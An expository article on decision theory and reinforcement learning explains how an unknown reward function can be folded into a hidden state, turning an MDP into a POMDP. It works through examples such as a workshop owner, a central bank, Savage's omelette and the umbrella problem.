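# Representing unknown reward or cost functions inside the state space in sequential decision problems

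## Decision problems with an unknown reward function

In a sequential decision problem, someone chooses several actions in turn, and each action can change the situation they face at the next choice. Examples include a shopkeeper restocking every month, a doctor adjusting a dose and a robot steering through a building. The mathematical models come mostly from operations research, control engineering and economics. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, builds on the same models. All these models need a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of an action and a state of the world. The decision maker wants to make this number as large as possible. Some fields instead minimise a cost function, which is the reward function with its sign reversed.

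In the usual models, the decision maker knows the reward function, but real decision makers often do not. For example, a manufacturer may know every machine on her floor but not know which of two designs a new customer will pay more for.

The standard way to handle an unknown reward function is to make it part of the state. The decision maker lists the reward functions she thinks possible, labels each one, and adds the true label to the known state as a component she cannot observe. She then has a known reward function on the larger state, which assigns rewards according to whichever candidate the label identifies. She is still just as uncertain, but her uncertainty is now about a hidden part of the state, so she can use the well-developed methods for problems with hidden states.

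The label is the reward parameter, θ. The list of candidates is the hypothesis set, Θ. The augmented state, (s, θ), pairs the ordinary state with the reward parameter.

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to dual control, a line of work in control engineering that began around 1961. Dual control can also treat a model's unknown parameters as unobservable states of the system and then plan under uncertainty about the state. They add that most later research of this kind assumes the reward function is known and only the effects of actions on the state are uncertain, because the dynamics of a domain are often hard to model beforehand while domain knowledge settles the reward.

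### A single decision

*Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) follows the statistician Abraham Wald in describing a one-shot decision with four ingredients: a set A of actions, a set S of states, a set C of consequences, and a consequence function ρ, also called an outcome function. Taking action a in state s has the consequence c = ρ(a, s). A state is whatever affects the outcome and is beyond the decision maker's control. Marinacci calls the four ingredients together a decision form.

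One example is a retailer who buys *a* units at a total cost of *c*(*a*) and sells them at a unit price *p* to customers who want *s* units. Her profit is *p* × min(*a*, *s*) − *c*(*a*). Suppose she buys 10 units at 3 each, the price is 5, and customers want only 8. Her revenue is 40 and her cost is 30, so her profit is 10. When she places the order, she knows the profit formula but not *s*.

Marinacci explicitly assumes that the decision maker knows all four ingredients before she chooses. Afterwards she observes the consequence, but not necessarily the state. At face value, this assumption excludes any decision maker who does not know what her actions will yield.

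Another of Marinacci's examples shows how little is excluded by assuming that the outcome function is known. A central bank sets an inflation target a. Actual inflation is the target plus a shock, and unemployment responds to both actual and planned inflation by amounts the bank does not know. Marinacci collects the unknown coefficients in a vector θ of five numbers and includes it in the state with the two shocks w and ε, so that s = (w, ε, θ). The outcome function then takes θ as an argument and is an explicit formula that the bank knows.

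In that formula, a one-point rise in the target changes unemployment by the sum of two coefficients: the response to actual inflation and the response to planned inflation. Suppose the response to actual inflation is −0.5. If the response to planned inflation is 0 (Marinacci's Samuelson–Solow economy), raising the target by two points lowers unemployment by one point. If the response to planned inflation is instead +0.5 (a Lucas–Sargent economy), the same rise leaves unemployment unchanged. The decision form represents the bank's uncertainty about how its policy works as uncertainty about the state.

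The bank's problem is easier in one respect, because the bank starts with a formula that has only five unknowns. A more general construction defines states as functions from actions to outcomes and needs no formula.

### Decisions in sequence

When choices follow one another, the model also has to describe how the state changes. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
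- a probability distribution over the starting state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a). If the reward is partly random, r stands for its average.

The decision maker sees the current state before each choice. "Markov" means that the probabilities of everything that follows depend only on the current state and action.

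Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop. The state is what the retailer knows about a customer, including the contents of the cart, and the action is the product the retailer advertises next. The customer then adds something to the cart, keeps browsing, or checks out. At check-out, the retailer earns the profit on the items in the cart.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use everything the decision maker has seen so far, but in an MDP a rule that looks only at the current state (and at the time left, if the problem has a fixed end) can normally do as well as any other. To compare policies one adds up the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

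r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which is acceptable in a problem that is certain to end. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum.

Write V\*(s) for the highest expected sum that any policy can reach from state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

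V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. If the problem has a fixed end, one solves the last step first, where only the immediate reward matters, and works backwards. The reward function r stands inside the equation, so a decision maker who lacks r cannot even write her problem down in this form.

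### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose decision maker does not see the state directly. After action a leads to state s′, she receives an observation o with probability Ω(o | s′, a). In the online shop, the decision maker may see the contents of the customer's cart but not the customer's age. The decision maker still knows the reward function but cannot always tell which state to apply it to.

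Since she cannot use the state, she uses a belief b, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything she has observed so far. Her belief before any observation is the prior. After each action and observation she revises it in two steps. She first carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, which gives each s′ the probability Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over s. Then she multiplies by the probability of what she actually saw and rescales, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

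b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N

Here N is the total, over all s′, of the expression in front of the division sign. The multiplying and rescaling are Bayes' rule.

One of Marinacci's decision makers is a manager who must accept or reject a large shipment of circuits without knowing what share is defective. Suppose the share is either 5% or 20%, and she gives each possibility a prior of 1/2. She tests one circuit and it fails. The shipment does not change during the test, so her belief stays the same when it is carried forward. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a failure gives 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.100 for the bad shipment and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the good one. The total is 0.125, so her belief that the shipment is bad rises to 0.100 ÷ 0.125 = 0.8.

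Now a second circuit works. The products are 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so her belief that the shipment is bad falls only to 0.64 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.77. One working circuit is weak evidence against a bad shipment, because most circuits work in either case.

The decision maker always knows the belief because she computes it herself. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose state is the belief, usually called a belief-MDP. The reward for an action in the belief-MDP is the average of the known rewards over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, or r(b, a) = E[r(s, a)] in the notation of *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026).

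Some papers augment the state s with θ itself, and others with the belief b about θ. The decision maker knows all of (s, b) but only part of (s, θ), because θ is hidden. The formal construction of a POMDP from an unknown reward function connects the two formulations. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) uses the belief formulation. It considers a controller that can collect a known payment at one end of a line or an uncertain payment at the other, and the augmented state is the position on the line together with the belief about the uncertain payment.

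### The workshop

A workshop has a two-week contract with a new customer. Each week it makes one product, A, B or C, and the customer pays what that product is worth to him. The owner does not know his valuation. She thinks there are two possibilities:

| Reward parameter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| θ2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The owner assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to each of θ1 and θ2. The customer's valuation stays the same for both weeks. The owner wants to maximize the expected total over the contract, without discounting. In the basic version, she sees the first week's payment before she chooses the second week's product.

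The three products are the actions, and the hypothesis set is {θ1, θ2}. The ordinary state records only the week, because nothing the owner makes in week 1 limits what she can make in week 2. The augmented state adds the row of the table, θ1 or θ2, so there are four augmented states, from (week 1, θ1) to (week 2, θ2). Making A earns 10 in the two states that contain θ1 and 0 in the two that contain θ2. The owner knows both numbers but cannot see which row applies.

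The payment is feedback, meaning any observation whose probability depends on θ. An answer to a direct question would also be feedback, as would seeing the customer choose between similar products in another shop. Marinacci's framework is static, but he notes that feedback plays a key role once the result of one decision becomes information for the next.

A real owner could not be as definite as the table, which assumes that the customer fits one of the two rows and that the 10 in one row and the 8 in the other are in the same unit of money.

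### Two other uses of the name

The phrase "state augmentation" is common in control theory and reinforcement learning, but it often refers to something other than including an unknown reward or cost function in the state. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of risk-averse control, describes the general method: define an extra variable, join its possible values to the original state space, and show that an algorithm using the enlarged state solves the problem. The method does not specify what the variable represents.

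In work on safety, the variable is usually a running total. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) considers a controller that must keep its accumulated safety cost within a budget d with certainty, not just on average. The ordinary state does not show how much of the budget remains, so a policy that uses only that state cannot become more careful as the budget runs down. The paper therefore adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step it becomes (z − l(s, a)) ÷ γₗ, where l is the safety cost and γₗ its discount factor. Once z falls below zero, the task cost becomes infinite (in practice, a large number). For example, ignoring the discount, a budget of 10 falls to 3 after costs of 3 and 4, so an action with a safety cost of 5 is ruled out. The task cost and the safety cost are both part of the problem definition.

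A similar variable appears when the aim is to limit risk. In *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021) want to reduce a stormwater system's maximum overflow, averaged over some fraction of the worst cases (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). They cannot compute this average by a Bellman recursion on the water levels alone, because the current levels do not record the worst overflow so far. An overflow of 2 units tomorrow sets a new maximum if the worst so far was 1 but not if it was 3, and today's water levels may be the same in both cases. Wei et al. therefore add the running maximum to the state. Other versions track a sum, an idea that *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011.

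The name is also used for rewards that depend on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same action in the same state only sometimes earns the reward. Adding to the state whether a request is outstanding makes the reward Markov. *Reward Machines* (2020) generalises this approach with a finite-state machine that moves from one internal state u to another as events occur, so that the reward is a Markov function of the pair (s, u). One limit is that a finite machine cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a place.

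With good records of what has already happened, the decision maker can work out the remaining budget, the running maximum and the outstanding request exactly, so she needs no prior for them. But the reward parameter θ was set before her first action, and record-keeping alone will not reveal it. To estimate θ, she needs relevant evidence and a prior to combine with it.

In these other augmentations, the reward or cost function is usually also known from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* is an exception. Its agent starts without knowing the conditions for reward, which depend on the past, and has to learn which feature of the history to add to the state.

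A model can need to add both a belief and a record of task progress to the physical state. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) plan for tasks with an order in time when the environment is unknown. Their state is (s, b, q), where s is the physical state, b is the agent's belief about the unknown parts of the environment, and q is an automaton state that records progress on the task. In their algorithm, the agent doesn't know how actions change the state, but their general definition also allows for an unknown reward function. The agent updates b from observations using Bayes' rule, while q follows the transition rule of an automaton that they build from the task description.

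The workshop could also need both. If the customer offered a bonus for getting the same product twice in a row, the owner would have to add last week's product to the state. She would know what that product was, since she made it, but she might still be unsure of θ.

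## Building states that settle the outcome of every action

For his theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage wanted states of the world detailed enough that anyone who knew the true state would also know the outcome of every available action. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, takes this to imply that exactly one state is true and that the consequences of all possible actions together fully describe it.

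By this standard, a decision maker who knows the state but not the outcome function is using states that are too coarse. In the workshop, the owner must split "week 1" into (week 1, θ1) and (week 1, θ2) before the state determines what product A will earn.

The obvious way to split a state is to add physical detail. In *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, Drechsler (2012) considers someone who throws a ball without knowing exactly where it will land. If the thrower added the wind, the air pressure, the mass of the ball and the angle of the throw to the state, they might be able to predict where it lands. But a workshop owner who doesn't know what a customer will pay has no comparable list of causes to add. Another construction leaves out the causes and builds the states from the outcomes themselves.

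### States as functions from actions to consequences

The construction starts with a set A of actions and a set C of consequences. A state is a function s that assigns one consequence to every action, so s(a) is what would happen if the decision maker did a. The state space is the set of all such functions, written Cᴬ. If A and C are finite, it has |C|^|A| members, because a state can assign any of the |C| consequences to each of the |A| actions. Karni credits this approach to Peter Fishburn (1970), to David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker (1987), and to his own work with Schmeidler (1991).

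The outcome function is now

ρ(a, s) = s(a)

The decision maker knows this function no matter how little she knows about the world, because it just returns the entry for a in the list s. Her uncertainty about outcomes is now uncertainty about which list is true.

Savage worked in the opposite order, taking states and consequences as given and defining an act as a function from states to consequences. Karni therefore distinguishes basic actions, which someone can carry out, from conceivable acts, which are all the functions from states to consequences. A basic action a corresponds to the act that yields the consequence s(a) in each state s, but most conceivable acts don't correspond to any basic action.

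Many of the functions in Cᴬ pair an action with a consequence it could not have. Karni writes Cₐ for the set of consequences that are feasible under action a, and calls a state null if it gives some action an infeasible consequence. Dropping the null states leaves a much smaller space, whose size is the product of the sizes of the sets Cₐ. People may disagree about which consequences are feasible, so two people facing the same choice can have different state spaces.

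Karni treats two background situations as the same state if every action has the same consequence in both. In his health example, he defines a patient's state for choosing treatments by test results and responses to treatment, and leaves the underlying causes in the background. In the workshop, θ1 would then be only the row of payments 10, 0, 6. A customer who likes A for its colour and one who likes it for its weight are in the same state if they pay the same amounts.

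### Savage's omelette

In Savage's best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage uses two states, a good egg and a rotten egg. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five. Using the saucer prevents that but leaves a saucer to wash.

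Karni builds the states from the actions instead. Breaking the egg into the bowl leads to either a six-egg omelette or no omelette. Using the saucer leads to a six-egg or a five-egg omelette, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing the egg away leads to a five-egg omelette. Savage had distinguished throwing away a good egg from throwing away a rotten one, but Karni merges the two because a cook who never opens the egg cannot tell them apart.

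That leaves five distinguishable consequences and three actions, so Cᴬ has 5³ = 125 members. Feasibility removes 121 of them, including every function in which throwing the egg away produces a six-egg omelette. The remaining 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states are:

| Action | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | six-egg omelette | no omelette | no omelette |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
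| Throw away | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

In s1 the egg would turn out good wherever the cook broke it, and in s4 it would turn out rotten. In s2 it would pass in the bowl but fail in the saucer, and in s3 the reverse would happen. Both s2 and s3 are possible if inspection can go wrong. If inspection is perfect, they are contradictory, which leaves only Savage's good egg (s1) and rotten egg (s4).

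Karni's point is that Savage's table builds in the modeler's assumption that inspection is perfect, whereas Karni's table lets the cook decide whether to assume this, by treating s2 and s3 as null or not.

### The workshop's 64 states

The same method applies to the workshop. The owner's table contains four different payments, 0, 6, 8 and 10, so there are 4³ = 64 functions from the three products to payments. If we write each function as its payments for A, B and C in that order, θ1 is (10, 0, 6) and θ2 is (0, 8, 6). The other 62 include (6, 6, 6), for a customer who values all the products equally, and (0, 0, 0), for a customer who wants none of them.

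The owner can cut this down if she is sure that A is worth either 10 or 0, that B is worth either 8 or 0, and that C is worth 6. Four states are left:

- (10, 0, 6), which is θ1;
- (0, 8, 6), which is θ2;
- (10, 8, 6), a customer who values both A and B;
- (0, 0, 6), a customer who values neither.

Her original table has only the first two. It depends on her further belief that this customer values exactly one of A and B, and she could be wrong about that, just as a cook could be wrong about the reliability of saucers.

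The number of conceivable acts grows much faster than the number of states. An act assigns one of four payments to each state, so there are 4² = 16 acts with only θ1 and θ2, 4⁴ = 256 with four states, and 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, with 64 states. Of the acts on 64 states, the owner can carry out only three. One that the owner can't carry out pays 10 in every state, which would require a product that every possible customer values at 10.

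If the owner chose only once, the two-state and four-state versions would lead to the same choice, provided she gave each product the same chance of success in both. Suppose she gives θ1 and θ2 probability 1/2 each, or gives each of the four states probability 1/4. Either way, A pays 10 with probability 1/2 and B pays 8 with probability 1/2. The expected payments are 5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so C is the best single choice.

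The two versions lead to different beliefs once she has seen a payment. If A pays 0, the two-state owner is certain that B would pay 8, while the four-state owner still gives it a probability of 1/2. A single choice depends only on the probabilities of each action's own consequences, but learning about one action from another depends on the joint probabilities of their consequences. A list of states with a probability for each determines both.

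### A formula with unknown coefficients

Listing every function would be hopeless for the central bank in the monetary policy example. It can choose any inflation target, and each consequence is a pair of numbers, unemployment and inflation. Marinacci gives the bank a formula instead. With a for the target, π for actual inflation and u for unemployment, it is

u = θ₀ + θ₁π + θ₂a + θ₃w

π = a + θ₄ε

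As before, w and ε are the shocks, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the responses to actual and planned inflation. The coefficient θ₀ is the unemployment rate without any policy, and θ₃ and θ₄ scale the shocks.

The formula rules out nearly all the functions in Cᴬ, but it lets the bank use evidence from one target to predict the effects of another. If the bank learns the coefficients from what happened at a target of 2, it also knows the average effect of a target of 4, which it has never tried. With unrestricted functions, evidence about one action helps predict the consequences of another only if the prior makes those consequences statistically dependent.

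The shocks vary from one occasion to the next, whereas θ is a fixed fact about the economy. Marinacci keeps them apart by writing each probability model m, meaning each candidate distribution over complete states, as a product:

m(w, ε, θ) = q(w, ε) × δ(θ)

The first factor, q, is the probability distribution of the shocks. The second, δ, is a point mass that gives probability 1 to a single vector of coefficients. Within each model, the economy's structure is therefore fixed and only the shocks are random. The bank is unsure because it has several such models in mind and does not know which is right.

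If the bank knows q, the models differ only in θ. It needs a prior μ over the coefficients, and it values a target by

V(a) = Σ μ(θ) [ Σ q(w, ε) v(ρ(a, w, ε, θ)) ]

where v is the utility of a consequence. The inner sum runs over the shocks in one economy and the outer sum over the possible economies. Marinacci notes that economists who work with rational expectations commonly assume a known q. If the bank does not know q, it needs a prior over pairs (q, θ), because each candidate model now combines a shock distribution with an economy. (In either case the bank can average its models into one predictive probability, which loses some information about them.)

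This example shows why an unknown q makes learning harder. Suppose θ₀ = 6, θ₁ = −0.5 and θ₃ = θ₄ = 1, and the bank is unsure whether θ₂ is 0 (the Samuelson–Solow economy) or 0.5 (the Lucas–Sargent economy). It sets a target of 2 and then observes inflation of 1 and unemployment of 6. Inflation was 1 below the target, so ε was −1. Unemployment should be 5.5 + w in the first economy and 6.5 + w in the second. Since it was 6, w was either +0.5 in a Samuelson–Solow economy or −0.5 in a Lucas–Sargent economy.

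If the bank knows that w is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, whatever the value of ε, it learns nothing about the economy from the observation. Both explanations are equally likely, so a prior of 1/2 on each stays at 1/2. If w is instead +0.5 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, which also averages to zero, the Lucas–Sargent explanation is impossible, and the same observation proves that the economy is Samuelson–Solow.

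How much the bank learns about its policy from the data depends on what it believes about the shocks. If it does not know which of these shock distributions is right, it starts by giving each of the four pairs of economy and distribution a probability of 1/4. It then multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed w under that pair. This chance is 1/2 for both economies under the first distribution. Under the second, it is 2/3 for the Samuelson–Solow economy and 0 for the other. The bank's belief in the Samuelson–Solow economy rises to (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3) = 0.7.

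### Does uncertainty about outcomes always reduce to uncertainty about the state?

The construction suggests a general argument that nobody ever needs a separate treatment of unknown outcome functions. It has four premises:

1. For each action open to the decision maker, there is exactly one consequence that would follow if she took it.
2. She can list the actions and the consequences.
3. She can give a probability to every function from the listed actions to the listed consequences.
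4. She values an action only for its consequences.

If all four conditions hold, she can take these functions as her states and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Her probabilities for the states then represent all her uncertainty about outcomes.

The philosophers Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, are the main critics of this move. They call it option uncertainty when someone doesn't know what consequence an action has in a given state. Their example is someone who takes an umbrella and knows that it will rain, but may still get wet because the umbrella has holes or the wind blows it inside out. They accept that this person can redescribe the problem so that the uncertainty is about the state, but they think the resulting uncertainty is more severe, meaning that it is harder to put precise probabilities on it.

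Bradley and Drechsler object to the assumption that each action has exactly one consequence in each state, because the world may not be deterministic. If nothing about a coin or the way someone tosses it settles how it will land, adding detail to the state won't give "toss the coin" a definite consequence. It also seems odd to say there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

Marinacci answers the mathematical part of this objection by adding a second component to the state. If each action in each ordinary state s₁ leads to a lottery with known chances, the second component, s₂, is a function from pairs of actions and ordinary states to consequences. Then ρ(a, s₁, s₂) = s₂(a, s₁), and s₂ can be any possible outcome function. The probability of a given s₂ is the product of the chances of all the consequences it lists.

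Suppose the customer pays 10 for A with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, 8 for B with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, and always 6 for C. The list (10, 8, 6) gets probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35, and so does (10, 0, 6). The lists (0, 8, 6) and (0, 0, 6) get 0.15 each. The lists in which A pays 10 have a total probability of 0.7, as before, so the owner ranks the products as she would have with the lotteries.

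Multiplying the chances treats the payments for A and B as independent. Nothing supports that assumption, but it makes no difference when only one choice is made. Marinacci calls the enlarged state space "just a formal construction" and considers the lotteries a more direct tool. Indeterminism is therefore a good reason not to think of every state as a fact that someone could discover, but such states can still be used in calculations.

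Savage admitted that nobody can plan even a picnic by considering every relevant contingency. Bradley and Drechsler add that someone may not know which conditions are sufficient for an umbrella to keep her dry. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who refines states by adding physical detail. It is less serious for Cᴬ, the set of functions from actions to consequences, because constructing it requires a list of actions and a list of consequences but no list of causes. A state in Cᴬ can specify that taking the umbrella keeps her dry without specifying the combination of wind, cloth and rain that makes this happen.

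Drechsler finds the same idea in philosophy. David Lewis took states to be "dependency hypotheses", each a maximally specific claim about how consequences depend on actions. Robert Stalnaker suggested describing a state by a string of conditionals of the form "if the agent did this, that would follow". These descriptions need no causes either, but they do need the right list of consequences, and a consequence that nobody has thought of appears in none of the functions.

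Bradley and Drechsler's main complaint concerns the need to assign a probability to every function from actions to consequences. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3, and an agent can take her umbrella or leave it at home. The possible consequences are staying dry and getting wet, so Cᴬ has four states. In dry weather, which has a probability of 0.7, she stays dry either way. The state in which she gets wet only if she takes the umbrella is null. The remaining 0.3 has to be divided between the state in which she stays dry only if she takes the umbrella and the state in which she gets wet regardless.

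The forecast gives no way to divide the 30% chance of rain between the two states. If x is the chance that the umbrella copes with the rain, their probabilities are 0.3x and 0.3(1 − x). Since x could be anywhere from 0 to 1, her chance of staying dry with the umbrella could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. She has a precise probability for rain but only a range for each new state. Drechsler describes ambiguity as a situation in which the decision maker's information about probabilities is coarser than the states on which the consequences depend.

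Whether she should take the umbrella can depend on the missing number, x. If getting wet costs 5 and carrying the umbrella costs 1, leaving it at home has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Taking it has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3(1 − x) × 5 = 2.5 − 1.5x, so she should take it only if x is more than 2/3.

But the decision maker needed x even before she redescribed the states. If she keeps "rain" and "no rain" as the states and is unsure what the umbrella does in the rain, she lacks the same number. Drechsler grants that total uncertainty stays the same, and writes that the added difficulty lies in assigning probabilities to states. So it seems fairer to say that the redescription moves a hard judgement to a place where Savage's theory requires a single number for it. A decision maker who is willing to put a prior on x can carry on. If she thinks any such prior would be made up, she has a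 real objection to the prior, but she would have it under either description.

**Caring only about consequences.** Under the principle Marinacci calls consequentialism, two actions that have the same consequence in every state are equally good. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) considers this reasonable when actions are merely a means to an end. If the workshop owner hates making product B, the usual fix is to include that dislike in the consequence, so that B leads to "8 and a week of unpleasant work".

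Drechsler raises a related worry, that people may choose differently when the same problem is described differently. Many experiments have found such framing effects, which count against the argument as a description of what people do. The argument still holds as advice if the decision maker's probabilities for the finer states within each coarse state add up to her probability for that coarse state. Drechsler doubts that they always will, since someone who reassesses her probabilities using a more detailed list of states may get different totals.

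### Treating unknown outcomes directly

Those who reject the reduction can instead describe the consequences vaguely enough that each is certain to follow. For example, taking the umbrella in the rain certainly leads to "having an umbrella in the rain". This moves the uncertainty from the state to the value of the outcome. As Bradley and Drechsler point out, the decision maker is then unsure how good that consequence is, since it might or might not include wet feet.

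A model can also let an action lead to a set of consequences in each state. Drechsler takes this approach from Paolo Ghirardato and considers it the most fruitful. In the workshop, A would lead to the set {0, 10}, B to {0, 8} and C to {6}. Drechsler uses this kind of model to explain why people tend to stick with what they have, assuming that the status quo has a known consequence and that people dislike not knowing which consequence an action will have. If C is the product the workshop has always made, an owner who dislikes not knowing would have a reason to keep making it.

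However, the sets alone do not show how likely each consequence is. If the owner becomes 90% sure of θ1, the expected payment for A is now 9, compared with 6 for C, but the sets do not change.

A decision maker can also keep her coarse states and use a separate probability for the consequences of each action. Bradley and Drechsler suggest that the long dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists is about which probability to use. Evidential theorists use the probability of the consequence given that she performs the action, while causal theorists use its probability on the supposition that she were to perform it. These can differ. People who carry umbrellas may well get wet more often than people who do not, because they carry them on rainy days, but this is no reason to leave an umbrella at home. Bradley and Drechsler side with the causal theorists here. The functions in Cᴬ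 fit that view naturally, since each one lists what would happen under every action, including those she does not take.

### What anyone can observe about the state

Nobody ever sees all of a function from actions to consequences, because choosing one action excludes the others. Karni gives the example of a patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins and can never find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. If the decision maker takes action a and observes consequence c, she learns only that the true state s satisfies s(a) = c.

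In the workshop, seeing A pay 10 reduces the 64 states to 16, since the payments for B and C could still be anything. The same observation reduces the four feasible states to two, and the states in the owner's original table to just θ1. With that table, she appears to have identified the state completely, but she has observed only one of its three payments and inferred the other two from her assumption that no customer values both A and B.

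In 1995, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler drew the stronger conclusion from this that nearly all the preferences Savage's theory requires are hypothetical. Savage derives a person's probabilities from her preferences. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it is sunny thinks rain more likely. His proof that these probabilities exist requires her to have a preference between every pair of conceivable acts. But when states are functions from actions to consequences, she can choose only among the basic actions. Gilboa later went further, saying that nobody could observe choices between the other acts even in principle.

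In the workshop example, an act might pay 10 if the customer would have paid 10 for A and 8 for B, and nothing otherwise. If the workshop makes one product for one sale, nobody will ever know whether this act should pay out. We therefore can't use a person's behaviour to test their supposed preference for the act, or the probability that Savage's theory would derive from that preference.

Karni replies that the theorist can find subjective probabilities without asking about all conceivable acts, because bets are enough. He imagines a race between two horses, Incumbent and Challenger. The only basic action is running the race, and there are three states: Incumbent wins, Challenger wins, or they tie. Some conceivable acts are impossible, such as a race that Challenger cannot win. But people can make a bet that pays money if Incumbent wins, and the odds that someone accepts reveal how probable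 she thinks that outcome is.

Battigalli and colleagues support this with a formal result. If a decision maker's preferences are transitive and she cares only about consequences, a theorist can recover her ranking of events by likelihood as long as every bet is conceivable. A bet gives one consequence if an event happens and another, possibly the same, if it does not. By their count, ten states and ten consequences give about 46,000 bets but ten billion acts. In the four-state workshop, 88 of the 256 acts are bets. They also note that some of the other acts are strange. A cook can easily imagine tossing a coin to decide where to break the egg, but would find it much harder to imagine an act that produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and ruins everything if it is good.

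The horse race is an easy case, however, because there is only one basic action. Once the race is over, everybody knows the true state in full. Karni's answer for problems with several actions is that people can often choose an action and a bet together. A homeowner in the path of a hurricane can board up the house and also buy insurance, which is a bet on the damage. (For the odds to reveal her beliefs, money must be worth the same to her whatever happens, which Robert Aumann doubted in a letter to Savage.)

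Pairs of this kind reveal what the homeowner believes about the damage if she boards up the house, and other pairs could reveal what she believes about the damage if she doesn't. No pair can reveal how she thinks the two damage levels are related, because no insurer will ever observe both. This gap doesn't matter when she has only one choice to make.

For bets that nobody can settle, Karni asks people what they would do. He admits that this departs from the usual method of inferring preferences from actual choices, and that it raises questions he does not resolve. He cites Savage, who considered such questioning a compromise when the theory is meant to describe behaviour, but "just the right" method when someone uses the theory to check whether her own decisions are consistent. The workshop owner is in that second position. She only needs to have probabilities and apply them consistently,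 even if an economist could not infer them from her behaviour.

Repeated decisions also narrow the gap if the customer's valuation stays the same for both weeks, because the owner can make A in the first week and B in the second, and so observe two entries of the same list. The owner can then settle a bet that the customer values both products, which was impossible after one sale. If the customer's tastes might change between the weeks, the outcome function has six entries instead of three, one for each product in each week. This gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible functions, and the second payment does not settle what B would have earned in the first week.

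## Adding the reward function to the hidden state

If the customer's valuation stays the same for both weeks, the workshop owner can use the first payment as evidence when choosing the second product. To find her best plan, she needs a model that includes the valuation, the passing of time and the evidence she will receive. She can build one from an ordinary MDP and a list of candidate reward functions.

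### The construction

The decision maker starts with

- an MDP whose states S, actions A and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) she knows;
- a hypothesis set Θ, with a reward function R(s, a; θ) for each θ in it;
- a prior b₀(θ);
- a feedback rule F(y | s, a; θ), which gives the probability of feedback y after action a in state s.

A single θ is drawn from the prior before the first action and then stays fixed. The decision maker sees s but not θ. In reinforcement learning terms, each draw of θ starts a new episode (Tec, Duan and Müller, 2022, *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning*).

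The corresponding POMDP has these parts:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| State | (s, θ) |
| Starting probabilities | those of the MDP for s, multiplied by b₀(θ) |
| Transitions | (s, θ) moves to (s′, θ) with probability P(s′ \| s, a), and θ never changes |
| Reward | R((s, θ), a) = R(s, a; θ) |
| Observation | the new state s′ and the feedback y |

In the workshop, (week 1, θ1) always leads to (week 2, θ1), and the owner observes that week 2 has begun and what the customer paid.

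In the usual POMDP notation, Ω(o | s′, a), the observation depends on the new state, but a payment often depends on the state in which the decision maker acted. The modeler can either let the observation depend on the old state as well or store the latest payment in the new state.

### Why both problems have the same solution

A policy chooses each action based on the observed history, which consists of the ordinary states, actions and feedback so far. Since θ is hidden in both problems, they have the same possible histories and therefore the same available policies. It remains to show that each policy has the same expected value in both.

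Take any policy π, and write hₜ for the history before action aₜ. In the original problem, the probability of a particular θ followed by a particular sequence of events is

b₀(θ) × p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × F(y₁ | s₀, a₀; θ) × π(a₁ | h₁) × …

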